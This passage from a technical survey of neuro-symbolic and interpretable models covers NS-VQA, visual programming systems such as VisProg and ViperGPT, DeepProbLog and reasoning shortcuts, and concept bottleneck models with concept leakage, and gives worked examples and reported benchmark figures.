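A person who can see two red objects to the left of the cylinder knows that the answer "1" is wrong, and can check the steps in order until one doesn't match the picture. Here that step is the colour filter, which has dropped the sphere. The program specified the right colour and the filter is a line of code, so the error must be in the table, which lists the sphere (object 3) as brown. Correcting that entry and rerunning the program gives 2. If the question parser had mistakenly produced relate_right instead, the table would be correct and the first wrong result would appear one step earlier.

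In NS-VQA, the picture affects the answer only through the table, which takes up less than 100 bytes, so anyone can work out exactly how a change to the table will affect the answer. Training on answers adjusts only the question parser, so it can't make the colour column represent something other than colour that helps with answers. But the table doesn't show why the detector made a mistake, such as labelling a red object brown.

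### Accuracy, and the labels behind it

NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly, slightly more than the Transparency by Design network or MAC. It needed only 270 annotated programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates, while Transparency by Design used 700,000. The question parser learned first from these programs, then by reinforcement learning on questions without annotated programs. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90.

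The scene parser needed more supervision. Yi and colleagues trained it on 4,000 images labelled with the outline, position and full set of attributes of every object. CLEVR does not include outlines, so they rendered new images with CLEVR's own software. MAC was trained without such labels, so the two models' accuracies are not directly comparable.

A model can learn to reach right answers through wrong programs, because the reward depends only on the answer. With 500 annotated programs for training, NS-VQA generated correct programs 88% of the time. The 2017 program writer with generic modules recovered only about half of the programs after training on 9,000, and it tended to reach right answers through long, wrong programs.

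The readable table did not prevent the fault that Mascharka and colleagues found in their own network. NS-VQA's detector had learned to infer shape from colour, so accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9% when cubes and cylinders swapped colours, a larger drop than in Mascharka's network. The fault was easy to repair because the system's parts are separate. Yi and colleagues replaced the part that recognises shape with a network that receives only grey images, and accuracy rose to 98.4% without training on images with the swapped colours.

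Questions that people had written about CLEVR images were harder for NS-VQA, which answered at most 67.8% of them correctly. Increasing the number of annotated programs from 500 to 18,000 did not help.

### Learning the attributes from answers

Full labels are easy to obtain for computer-generated scenes but harder to obtain for photographs. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) trained a model without the attribute labels and annotated programs, using images with questions and answers.

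Their system represents each object by a hidden state. For each attribute, a small network maps that hidden state into a separate space, where every possible value has its own learned vector. The probability that object o is a cube is

P(cube) = σ((cos(ShapeOf(o), v_cube) − γ) / τ)

where ShapeOf is the small network for shape, v_cube is the vector for "cube", and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. σ is the logistic function, and γ and τ are constants. With γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, say, a cosine of 0.6 gives a probability of 98%, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 27%.

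The executor then works with probabilities instead of definite entries. A filter for "red" returns the probability that each object is red. Every step is differentiable in these probabilities, so training can use an error in the answer to adjust the vectors. If the system answers "sphere" when the red object is a cube, training makes the object it selected look more like a cube, or makes a different object look more like the red one. A single question isn't enough to determine which change is right, but training on thousands of questions that use the same words makes errors less likely.

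Mao and colleagues found that training had to progress from simple questions to complex ones. They began with questions about single objects in scenes of at most three objects, moved on to spatial relations, and only then used complex questions.

The Concept Learner matched MAC's 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR with about a tenth of the training images. With that little data, MAC reached 67.3% and Transparency by Design 54.2%. The Concept Learner's attributes matched CLEVR's true labels about 99% of the time. This check matters more than it does for NS-VQA because answers directly shape the Concept Learner's attributes. Spatial relations were less accurate because CLEVR has no questions directly about the relation between two objects.

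Besides questions and answers, the Concept Learner needed 4,000 images with labelled boxes to train its object detector. When it learned its attributes only from the restricted colours, it too began to infer shape from colour. Mao and colleagues avoided this by training the attribute networks beforehand and freezing them. On photographs, where an off-the-shelf grammatical parser produced the programs, the Concept Learner was about as accurate as ordinary networks.

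### From rendered blocks to photographs

Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, created a test of multi-step questions about real photographs. It has 113,000 images and 22 million questions, with a balanced subset of 1.7 million. Each image comes with a scene graph, a list of its objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Software fills question patterns from this graph, so every question has a program. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the program is

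select: table → filter: white → relate(subject, on): apple → query: color

CLEVR has three shapes and eight colours, while GQA's vocabulary has 2,690 classes of objects, attributes and relations. A scene parser would have to recognise all of them to fill in a table like NS-VQA's. To discourage guessing, Hudson and Manning made the answers more evenly distributed within each group of questions, but a network that read only the question still got 42.1% right. Strong models of the time got 54.1%, and people got 89.3%.

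VisProg, the system in Gupta and Kembhavi's *Visual Programming* (2022), answers questions about images without training a recogniser or a question parser. It gives the language model GPT-3 about 20 example questions with their programs, and GPT-3 then writes a program for the new question without access to the image. The program can call 20 modules, including pretrained vision networks and ordinary code. For example, to decide which side of some people in helmets a truck is on, the program finds the people, crops the image to one side of them, and uses ViLT, a question-answering network, to check the crop for a truck.

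On a sample of GQA, VisProg scored 50.5%, while ViLT, given the whole question, scored 47.8%. On NLVR2, the task with pairs of photographs, VisProg scored 62.4%, while a version of ViLT trained for the task scored 76.3%.

VisProg also records the output of every step, and Gupta and Kembhavi tried using these records to fix failures. Users inspected the records and then reworded their instructions, for instance by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". The share of correct image edits rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. This is better evidence of usefulness than a rating of clarity, but it's hard to say how much the records contributed without a comparison group that reworded instructions without seeing them.

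*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) has a language model write unrestricted Python. In one example, about sharing muffins fairly between children, the program calls a detector, which finds eight muffins and two children, and Python does the division. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA without any training for it. This was modestly better than the 44.7% that BLIP-2, the network it calls for simple questions about images, scored by itself, but far below the 72.1% scored by the best network trained on GQA at the time.

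### Programs against end-to-end models

Newer program-writing systems compete with multimodal models, which answer directly from images and text. *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested VADAR, in which language models first write a library of functions suited to the questions. *pySpatial* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave programs access to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The table compares each system with the best end-to-end model in the same test, by kind of question. MindCube shows a scene from several viewpoints, and Omni3D-Bench asks about sizes and distances in photographs.

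| Questions | Program-writing system | Best end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, numbers | VADAR 53.3% | GPT-4o 52.3% |
| CLEVR, yes or no | VADAR 65.3% | GPT-4o 63.0% |
| CLEVR, multiple choice | VADAR 40.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.2% |
| MindCube, a central object and its surroundings | pySpatial 60.5% | DeepSeek-VL2-Small 50.4% |
| MindCube, camera rotation | pySpatial 43.2% | Claude 4 Sonnet 48.4% |
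| Omni3D-Bench, measurements | pySpatial 38.6% | GPT-4o 35.5% |
| Omni3D-Bench, counts | pySpatial 22.9% | GPT-4o 28.1% |

Neither approach is more accurate on every benchmark. End-to-end models score higher overall on CLEVR, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 58.9% and the program writer VADAR 53.6%. pySpatial, which also writes programs, scores higher on MindCube and, narrowly, on Omni3D-Bench. Older program writers are well behind on CLEVR, where VisProg scores 31.2% and ViperGPT 26.2%. All of the end-to-end models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have changed the order.

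Programs do best when answering a question takes several exact steps. Cheng and colleagues found this for questions about sets of objects, on which the end-to-end model CogVLM scored between 24.0% and 37.5%. Their program-writing system still scored higher than the end-to-end models after they gave those models the same outside facts, such as nutritional values.

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) make the clearest comparison, keeping the rule fixed and changing the number of objects. They fine-tuned a multimodal model on the images with the fewest objects and compared it with ViperGPT and their own system, VLC. VLC's design is similar to that of NS-VQA. A multimodal model lists the objects, and a logical circuit compiled from the rule computes the answer. Each arrow runs from accuracy on images with three objects or digits to accuracy on images with seven.

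| Rule | Fine-tuned model | ViperGPT | VLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all objects of the same shape share a colour? | 100.0% → 57.8% | 96.6% → 84.7% | 96.0% → 92.2% |
| Is the number of ones odd? | 99.8% → 52.0% | 85.7% → 42.7% | 97.4% → 60.3% |
| What do two handwritten numbers add up to? | 79.7% → 1.4% | 19.7% → 0.0% | 54.6% → 52.1% |

The fine-tuned model was best on images like those it was trained on but fell to around chance on the longer yes-or-no tasks, so it had evidently not learned the rule. ViperGPT wrote correct programs even for addition, but it failed almost completely on that task because its detector could not find the digits.

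Perception is now generally the main weakness of these systems. But in 2022, wrong programs were VisProg's leading source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the samples that Gupta and Kembhavi inspected. Luo and colleagues inspected about 100 MindCube answers and traced errors in 6% to a bad program, 13% to the reconstruction and 20% to the multimodal model that gives the final answer. When Marsili and colleagues replaced VADAR's vision models with perfect ones, its CLEVR accuracy rose from 53.6% to 83.0%.

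A correct answer is also weak evidence that the system identified the objects correctly, because a wrong table can easily give the right answer to a yes-or-no question. On the seven-object shape-and-colour task, VLC scored 62.4% for recognising the objects but 92.2% for the answers.

### Readable programs with opaque components

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is a fair claim about the code, because Python carries out exactly the steps in the program, but it doesn't cover what happens inside the models that the code calls.

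*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes a case in which VisProg had to determine whether an image contained a plastic laptop or chair. The program was correct. It located the laptop and called a question-answering network to check the material, but the network scored "no" at 0.69 and "yes" at 0.30, so the final answer was wrong. A reader can find the step that failed, as in the table of four objects, but can't see why the network failed to recognise plastic.

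How much this matters depends on how much of the task each opaque component handles. NS-VQA's networks only recognise objects and translate questions, whereas newer programs can pass the whole question to a neural network. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2026) describes a program that compares the height of a fireplace with the heights of some furniture. It detects the objects, multiplies each one's height in pixels by its distance from the camera, and divides the results. But if the detector misses the fireplace or the coffee table, the program passes the original question to a multimodal model and returns that model's answer. This fallback is an explicit residual channel, and when the program uses it, none of the readable arithmetic contributes to the answer.

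In pySpatial, the final model always receives the original images along with the program's output, so its answer may not follow from that output. Anyone inspecting such a system needs the code and a record of which steps ran and what they returned. *VisualCoding* is stricter. It learns a rule from training examples for when to trust a program, and returns the answer only if the new input satisfies that rule and the run is valid.

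## DeepProbLog: neural classifiers inside logical rules

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner learned what a cube looks like from questions and answers, because errors in its answers could flow back through the program to its classifiers. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends this method to logical rules in general. It builds on ProbLog, a programming language for uncertain facts, and lets neural networks supply some of the probabilities. A person writes the rules, so they are readable from the start, but the facts are harder to trust because training usually checks only the final answer.

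### Facts with probabilities

A ProbLog program consists of facts, each with a probability, and rules that derive further facts from them. In a standard example, a burglary happens with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and she calls if it goes off and she hears it. The facts are independent, so the alarm goes off with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and Mary calls with probability 0.14.

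A neural predicate is a statement whose probability comes from a neural network. The main example in the 2018 paper adds handwritten digits. The statement digit(X, N) means that image X shows the digit N, and an image classifier gives a probability for each N from 0 to 9. One written rule does the rest:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2

The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Each training example is a pair of images labeled with the sum of their digits, and the individual images have no digit labels.

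### One training step

Suppose the images show a 1 and a 2, so the correct sum is 3. A half-trained classifier gives the (invented) probabilities in the "now" columns below. For the second image, it gives 7 the highest probability.

| Digit | First image, now | First image, if the sum is 3 | Second image, now | Second image, if the sum is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
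| 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Four pairs of digits add up to 3, so the rule gives a sum of four products:

P(sum = 3) = P(0)P(3) + P(1)P(2) + P(2)P(1) + P(3)P(0)
= 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.21

The "if the sum is 3" columns show each digit's share of that 0.21. Reading the images as 1 and 2 contributes 0.18, or 86% of the total, and pairs that include a 7 contribute nothing.

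Training minimises −ln P(sum = 3). Each step changes a digit's logit in proportion to its share minus its current probability. Here the probability of a 1 rises for the first image, the probability of a 2 rises for the second, and every other digit becomes less likely. The logit of the mistaken 7 falls the most. The rule passes the gradient for each logit back to the classifier, and ordinary training uses it to adjust the weights.

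A single sum can also reinforce a mistake, as it would have here if the classifier had leaned towards 2 and 1 instead. Other training examples correct the mistake, and some are more informative than others. A sum of 0 or 18 fits only one pair of digits, while a sum of 9 fits ten.

### What a written rule is worth

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, the extended paper by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), compares the system with an ordinary image network that classifies its input directly as one of the possible sums.

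| Task | Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Add two digits | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| Add two digits | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Add two two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Add two two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Add two two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

The ordinary network has to learn to add as well as to read digits, so the comparison shows how much a correct rule helps, but not how much accuracy a network loses by being readable. The rule helps most when data is scarce, although DeepProbLog's result with 300 examples varied a lot between runs (± 25 points). The rule also helps when labels are unreliable. With 60% of the sums replaced by random ones, DeepProbLog scored 92.9% and the ordinary network 52.7%.

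Manhaeve and colleagues also used the classifier trained on single-digit sums to add two-digit numbers, without further training, and it scored 93.4%. This is good evidence that it had learned the digits themselves, since misreading a digit in the tens column changes the answer by at least ten.

### The cost of exact answers

To compute an answer's exact probability, DeepProbLog has to account for every combination of facts that could produce that answer. Two images of digits have 100 possible combinations, and eight images have 100 million. The general problem belongs to the #P-complete class of counting problems, which have no known fast solution. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses repeated parts, but for some rules the circuit becomes too large.

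In one task, the program already contains a sorting procedure, and a network learns only when to swap two numbers. Training time grew from 11 seconds with lists of two numbers to 245 seconds with lists of six.

Logic Tensor Networks avoid the enumeration by replacing probabilities with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. By default "a and b" becomes the product ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) builds each logical operator from standard neural-network operations, so evaluating a rule is as simple as running a few more layers. For "all", *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the formula

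1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

where the uᵢ are the n individual degrees of truth and p sets the strictness. If two statements are fully true and a third is true to degree 0.4, "all three are true" scores 0.80 with p = 1 and 0.65 with p = 2.

The computational shortcut changes the logic. "A or A" means the same as "A", but if A is true to degree 0.5, the formula for "or" gives "A or A" a value of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, list this as a general problem with such systems. They add that the best score may not correspond to any true-or-false solution of the rules, and that training gets stuck more easily.

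*Scallop* (2023) describes a logic language that leaves the choice to the programmer. The language attaches a tag to every fact and combines the tags as the rules run. The type of tag determines whether the reasoning is ordinary, probabilistic or differentiable. One option keeps only the k most probable ways of deriving each result. With k = 1, the digit example would give 0.18 instead of 0.21, and training would ignore the other three pairs.

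### Right sums from wrong digits

A fixed rule can't compensate for a classifier's misreadings, unlike the count module in the 2020 study of module networks. But the classifier can learn misreadings that cancel out when the rule is applied. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the model reaches the right answers through correct rules but misidentifies the concepts. It differs from concept leakage, where a variable carries information beyond what its name describes.

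If every training pair contains one even digit and one odd digit, a classifier could read every even digit as one higher and every odd digit as one lower and still get every sum right. For example, it would read 4 and 7 as 5 and 6, which also add up to 11. More pairs of this kind would not correct the misreadings, because the loss is already as low as it can be.

Some algebra shows that this is the only shortcut here, as long as one classifier reads each image separately and always reads a given digit the same way. Let f(d) be its reading of the digit d. For every even digit e and odd digit o, a correct sum requires

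f(e) + f(o) = e + o, or f(e) − e = o − f(o)

The left side doesn't depend on o and the right side doesn't depend on e, so both equal the same constant, c. The classifier therefore raises every even digit by c and lowers every odd digit by c. Since 0 can't go down and 8 can go up by at most 1, c is either 0 (the correct reading) or 1 (the shortcut).

Pairs of equal digits rule out the shortcut. Two 4s sum to 8, but the shortcut classifies them as two 5s, which sum to 10. In general, f(d) + f(d) = 2d only if f(d) = d, so an equal pair determines how its digit must be classified, regardless of the other data. In this example, one equal pair determines all ten digits because it forces c to be 0.

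Equal pairs do not help with some rules, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Two 0s and two 1s both give "false", so a classifier that swaps 0 and 1 gets every answer right even if the training data contain every combination. Marconato and colleagues report a general result that other researchers proved in 2023. If the same classifier reads every image separately, and the rule gives a different answer for each set of equal concepts (such as two 0s or two 1s), then reducing the error on answers to zero also reduces the error on concepts to zero.

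### Counting the possible misreadings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned the problem into a count. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, α(g) the concepts that the model reports, and β the rule. A reading α fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data

The correct reading always fits, and any other reading that fits is a shortcut.

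Their driving example has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Three of the four combinations of these two concepts mean "stop". A network that reads the whole scene at once can report any of those three in place of any other, so 3³ = 27 different readings always lead to the right driving decision. Only one of them identifies both concepts correctly, and one of the others reports every pedestrian as a red light. If the rule also requires a green light before driving on, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the number of such readings rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

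The condition shows that a designer can reduce the number of readings that fit by using a stricter rule or training data that contain more combinations of concepts. The designer can also choose an architecture that limits which readings the network can learn, or a training objective that rewards more than correct answers.

Architecture made a large difference in one of the 2023 experiments. Marconato and colleagues trained models on digit addition, with all 100 pairs of digits in the data, and for each method kept 30 models that fitted the data almost perfectly. When the network processed both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks learned a shortcut, but none did when it processed each image separately.

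### Shortcuts in experiments

Manhaeve and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2019, before it was named. In one experiment, the sum was also an image of a digit, and the classifier soon classified every image as 0, which satisfied the addition rule because 0 + 0 = 0. In another, two networks were trained to recognise two coins from pictures labelled only "same" or "different". Over 100 runs, the networks learned the intended meaning of heads and tails in 11%, learned a different meaning that fitted the labels equally well in 33%, and failed to solve the task in 56%. Labelling one of the coins in ten pictures raised the share of runs with the intended meaning to 92%.

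Reading images separately does not ensure that a model identifies the digits correctly when the training data lack important combinations. The 2023 paper trained models on only 16 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. On a 0–100 F1 scale, DeepProbLog scored 85.1 for the sums and 0.1 for the digits, while Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3. Checking only the sums would have missed both systems' failure to identify the digits.

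The same paper tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of photographs from real driving. The model identifies 21 concepts, such as a red light or an obstacle, and rules derive which of four actions are allowed. It scored 71.4 for actions but 39.4 for concepts.

These shortcuts do no harm if only the car's actions matter and the rules stay the same, because the output still obeys those rules. But the system may explain a stop by reporting a red light when the camera saw a pedestrian. The confusion also becomes dangerous if someone reuses the classifier in an ambulance with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency.

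Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues measured this case in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). Their suite, rsbench, contains tasks with known shortcuts, including computer-rendered traffic scenes whose correct concepts are known. Scores here run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Concepts | Actions, usual rules | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
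| DeepProbLog | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary network | – | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | – | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Both rule-based systems got worse when the rules changed, as one would expect if they had confused concepts. The ordinary network's performance dropped the most, but it has no written rule to replace. The network built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, also has no written rules, yet it did best under the emergency rules. Good pretraining may therefore matter more than the rules for this kind of robustness, though one set of rendered scenes is not enough evidence to be sure.

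### Remedies

Marconato and colleagues tried three additions to training on the 16 pairs of digits. One was to label some of the digits. Another was reconstruction, in which a second network has to redraw the image from the reported digit and a description of the handwriting. The third was an entropy term, which rewards the classifier for using all ten digits about equally often.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog, sums | DeepProbLog, digits | Logic Tensor Networks, sums | Logic Tensor Networks, digits |
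|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Digit labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Digit labels and entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

No single addition solved the problem, but labels and entropy together nearly did. Reconstruction doesn't penalise a model that swaps digits in pairs, such as 4 with 5, because the swap loses no information and the model can still redraw every image. It does penalise a model that classifies two different digits as the same one, since the second network then lacks the information to draw the right digit.

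Training on several tasks at once worked very well where a suitable second task existed. On another small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog's score for the digits was 0.0 when it learned only sums, 37.6 when it learned only products, and 99.8 when it learned both. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, but only 4 and 5, in either order, also have the product 20.

On the harder driving task, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. A classifier trained on the concept labels alone scored 60.3, so 60.5 is probably close to the best this data allows. Some of the labels are poor, especially those needed for turning left. Without labels, the entropy term raised the concept score only to 48.1, but the action score also rose slightly, to 72.1.

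Labelling takes a lot of work, and in the worst case a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes some options that take less work. A designer can add a rule, for instance that a light is never red and green at once, but adding rules to arithmetic would change what addition means. Prototypes need only a few labelled examples of each concept, but they rely on examples of the same concept lying close together in the network's hidden states.

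If no labels are available, an ensemble can reveal which concepts are doubtful. An engineer trains several models until each gives accurate answers, then compares the concepts they predict. In the example with one even and one odd digit, some models might classify a 4 as 4 and others as 5. Their average prediction would be split between the two, a sign that the training data don't determine which is correct. BEARS, a method from 2024, uses this kind of disagreement, which flags doubtful concepts but doesn't correct them. Agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are right, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

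### Checking a task before training

Shortcuts depend largely on the rule and the data, so a designer can look for them before training. The rsbench counting tool, countrss, translates the condition on α into a logical formula and counts its solutions. When the data contain all combinations of three bits, it finds 6 readings that fit the rule "all three are 1" and 24 that fit a three-bit exclusive or, including the correct reading in both counts. With only one training example, the count for exclusive or rises to 192.

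*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) improves on these checks with a procedure that can certify that a task has no shortcuts. It also shows that deciding this is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large task. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines a related approach, which counts two shortcuts as the same failure if they differ only by a renaming that the rules permit. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encoded rules and constraints in one matrix and found that how a system connects its rules to the network strongly affects whether it avoids shortcuts.

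The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues compares ten remedies for shortcuts. Researchers had tried four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, and none had removed all the shortcuts. Nobody had yet evaluated the other six on it.

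## Concept bottleneck models: predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model depends from the start on concept labels, which were one of the remedies for reasoning shortcuts. One network takes the input and scores each concept on a fixed list. A second, usually much simpler, model predicts the answer from those scores alone. NS-VQA's table of objects works similarly, but a program computes the answer from it. In a concept bottleneck model, the second model learns its rule from data, so nobody has to write one.

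The idea is older than its name, but early versions for recognising faces and animals soon fell behind ordinary networks in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it by resizing one layer of an ordinary image network to have one number per concept, and penalising the network when those numbers differ from the concept labels. The first network, g, computes the concept numbers from the input x, and a second model, f, uses them to make the prediction, f(g(x)).

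A radiologist using such a model can check whether it would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur by changing the bone-spur score and running f again. The result is information about the model and not about the patient's knee.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and the correct answer y. Let L_C measure the error on the concepts and L_Y the error on the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes, in which every loss is summed over the training examples:

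| Training | First network, g | Second model, f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Minimise L_C(g(x), c) | Minimise L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Minimise L_C(g(x), c) | With g fixed, minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | Minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c) | The same loss, at the same time |

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives the first network's imperfect scores only after training. Sequential training lets f adapt to those scores. Joint training also lets the scores change if that improves the final prediction, and λ sets how much weight the concept labels get. A λ close to zero gives an ordinary network, and a very large λ approaches sequential training.

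### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify birds from 200 species in the 11,788 photographs of the CUB dataset, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes.

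The matched baseline has the same architecture but no concept penalty. Koh and colleagues also trained a multitask network, which predicts the concepts as a side task and doesn't use them for the answer. The knee column gives the root mean square error, which is roughly how far a typical prediction is from the correct grade.

| Model | Knee grade, error | Bird species, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
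| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with joint training and by more than 6 points with the other schemes. The multitask network is arguably the fairer comparison, because it also learns from the concept labels. Compared with that network, the jointly trained bottleneck model is 3.7 points less accurate on birds.

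Good concepts can also save data. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simple case in which every relation is linear. With k concepts, d input numbers, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer, they show that with plenty of data

(excess error with bottleneck) / (excess error without) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

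With ten concepts and a thousand input numbers, the bound is 0.1 if the concepts have a tenth as much noise as the answer. It rises to about 0.5 if the concepts are as noisy as the answer.

The bottleneck also reduced errors when backgrounds changed between training and test. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the network that predicts concepts is less likely to rely on any one of them. The bottleneck's error rate is still very high, and other concepts or other changes of background might not give the same benefit.

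### Correcting the concepts by hand

A person who sees a wrong concept score can correct it, and f then updates the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so the experiment shows how much correct scores reduce the error but not how often a doctor would supply them.

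The independent model started slightly worse than the others but did best once all ten concepts were correct, because its second model had been trained on true concepts. In a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error, evidently because the scores no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

Bird classification needed more corrections. Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts, such as "red wing" and "black wing", as a group, and had to correct several groups to see a large gain. They call these results optimistic because they had cleaned up noisy labels by giving every bird of a species the same concept labels. A simulated expert who reports the wing colour therefore never makes a mistake and never meets an unusual bird.

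### How a concept score can carry the class

A concept score is usually a probability, and a probability has room for more than "yes" or "no". Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts should be useless. But the first network can give cats a slightly higher score for fur and dogs a slightly higher score for tail. In this version, with invented numbers, f uses 200 × (fur − tail) as the logit for "cat":

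| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Logit for "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.97 | 0.95 | 4 | 98.2% |
| A dog | 0.95 | 0.97 | −4 | 1.8% |
| The dog, after a person confirms the fur | 1.00 | 0.97 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Either animal, after a person confirms both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50.0% |

This is concept leakage. Every score in the table correctly describes the animal, and anyone who checks them will find that the model recognises fur and tails very well. Yet the model's answer depends entirely on a difference of 0.02, and if a person correctly confirms that the dog has fur, the model changes its answer to "cat".

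Joint training rewards the trick. Lowering one score from 0.97 to 0.95 raises the concept loss by about 0.02 (from −ln 0.97 to −ln 0.95), but it lowers the loss on the answer from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.02.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as the information about the answer that the scores add once the yes-or-no concepts are known:

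I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here ĉ stands for the scores, c for the yes-or-no concepts, and H for the remaining uncertainty. If cats and dogs are equally common, the two concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

### Leakage in trained models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee models by training models with only one of the ten concepts. They compared these with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. A model that uses only the concept should do no better than this predictor.

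| Model | Error with one concept (range over ten) | Error with concept 10 only | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model using only concept 10 has about the same error as Koh's ordinary network, so a single number labelled as one clinical finding contained almost all the network's information about the grade. Under the other two schemes, the error stayed close to what the true value of the concept allows. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that does what a bottleneck is meant to do.

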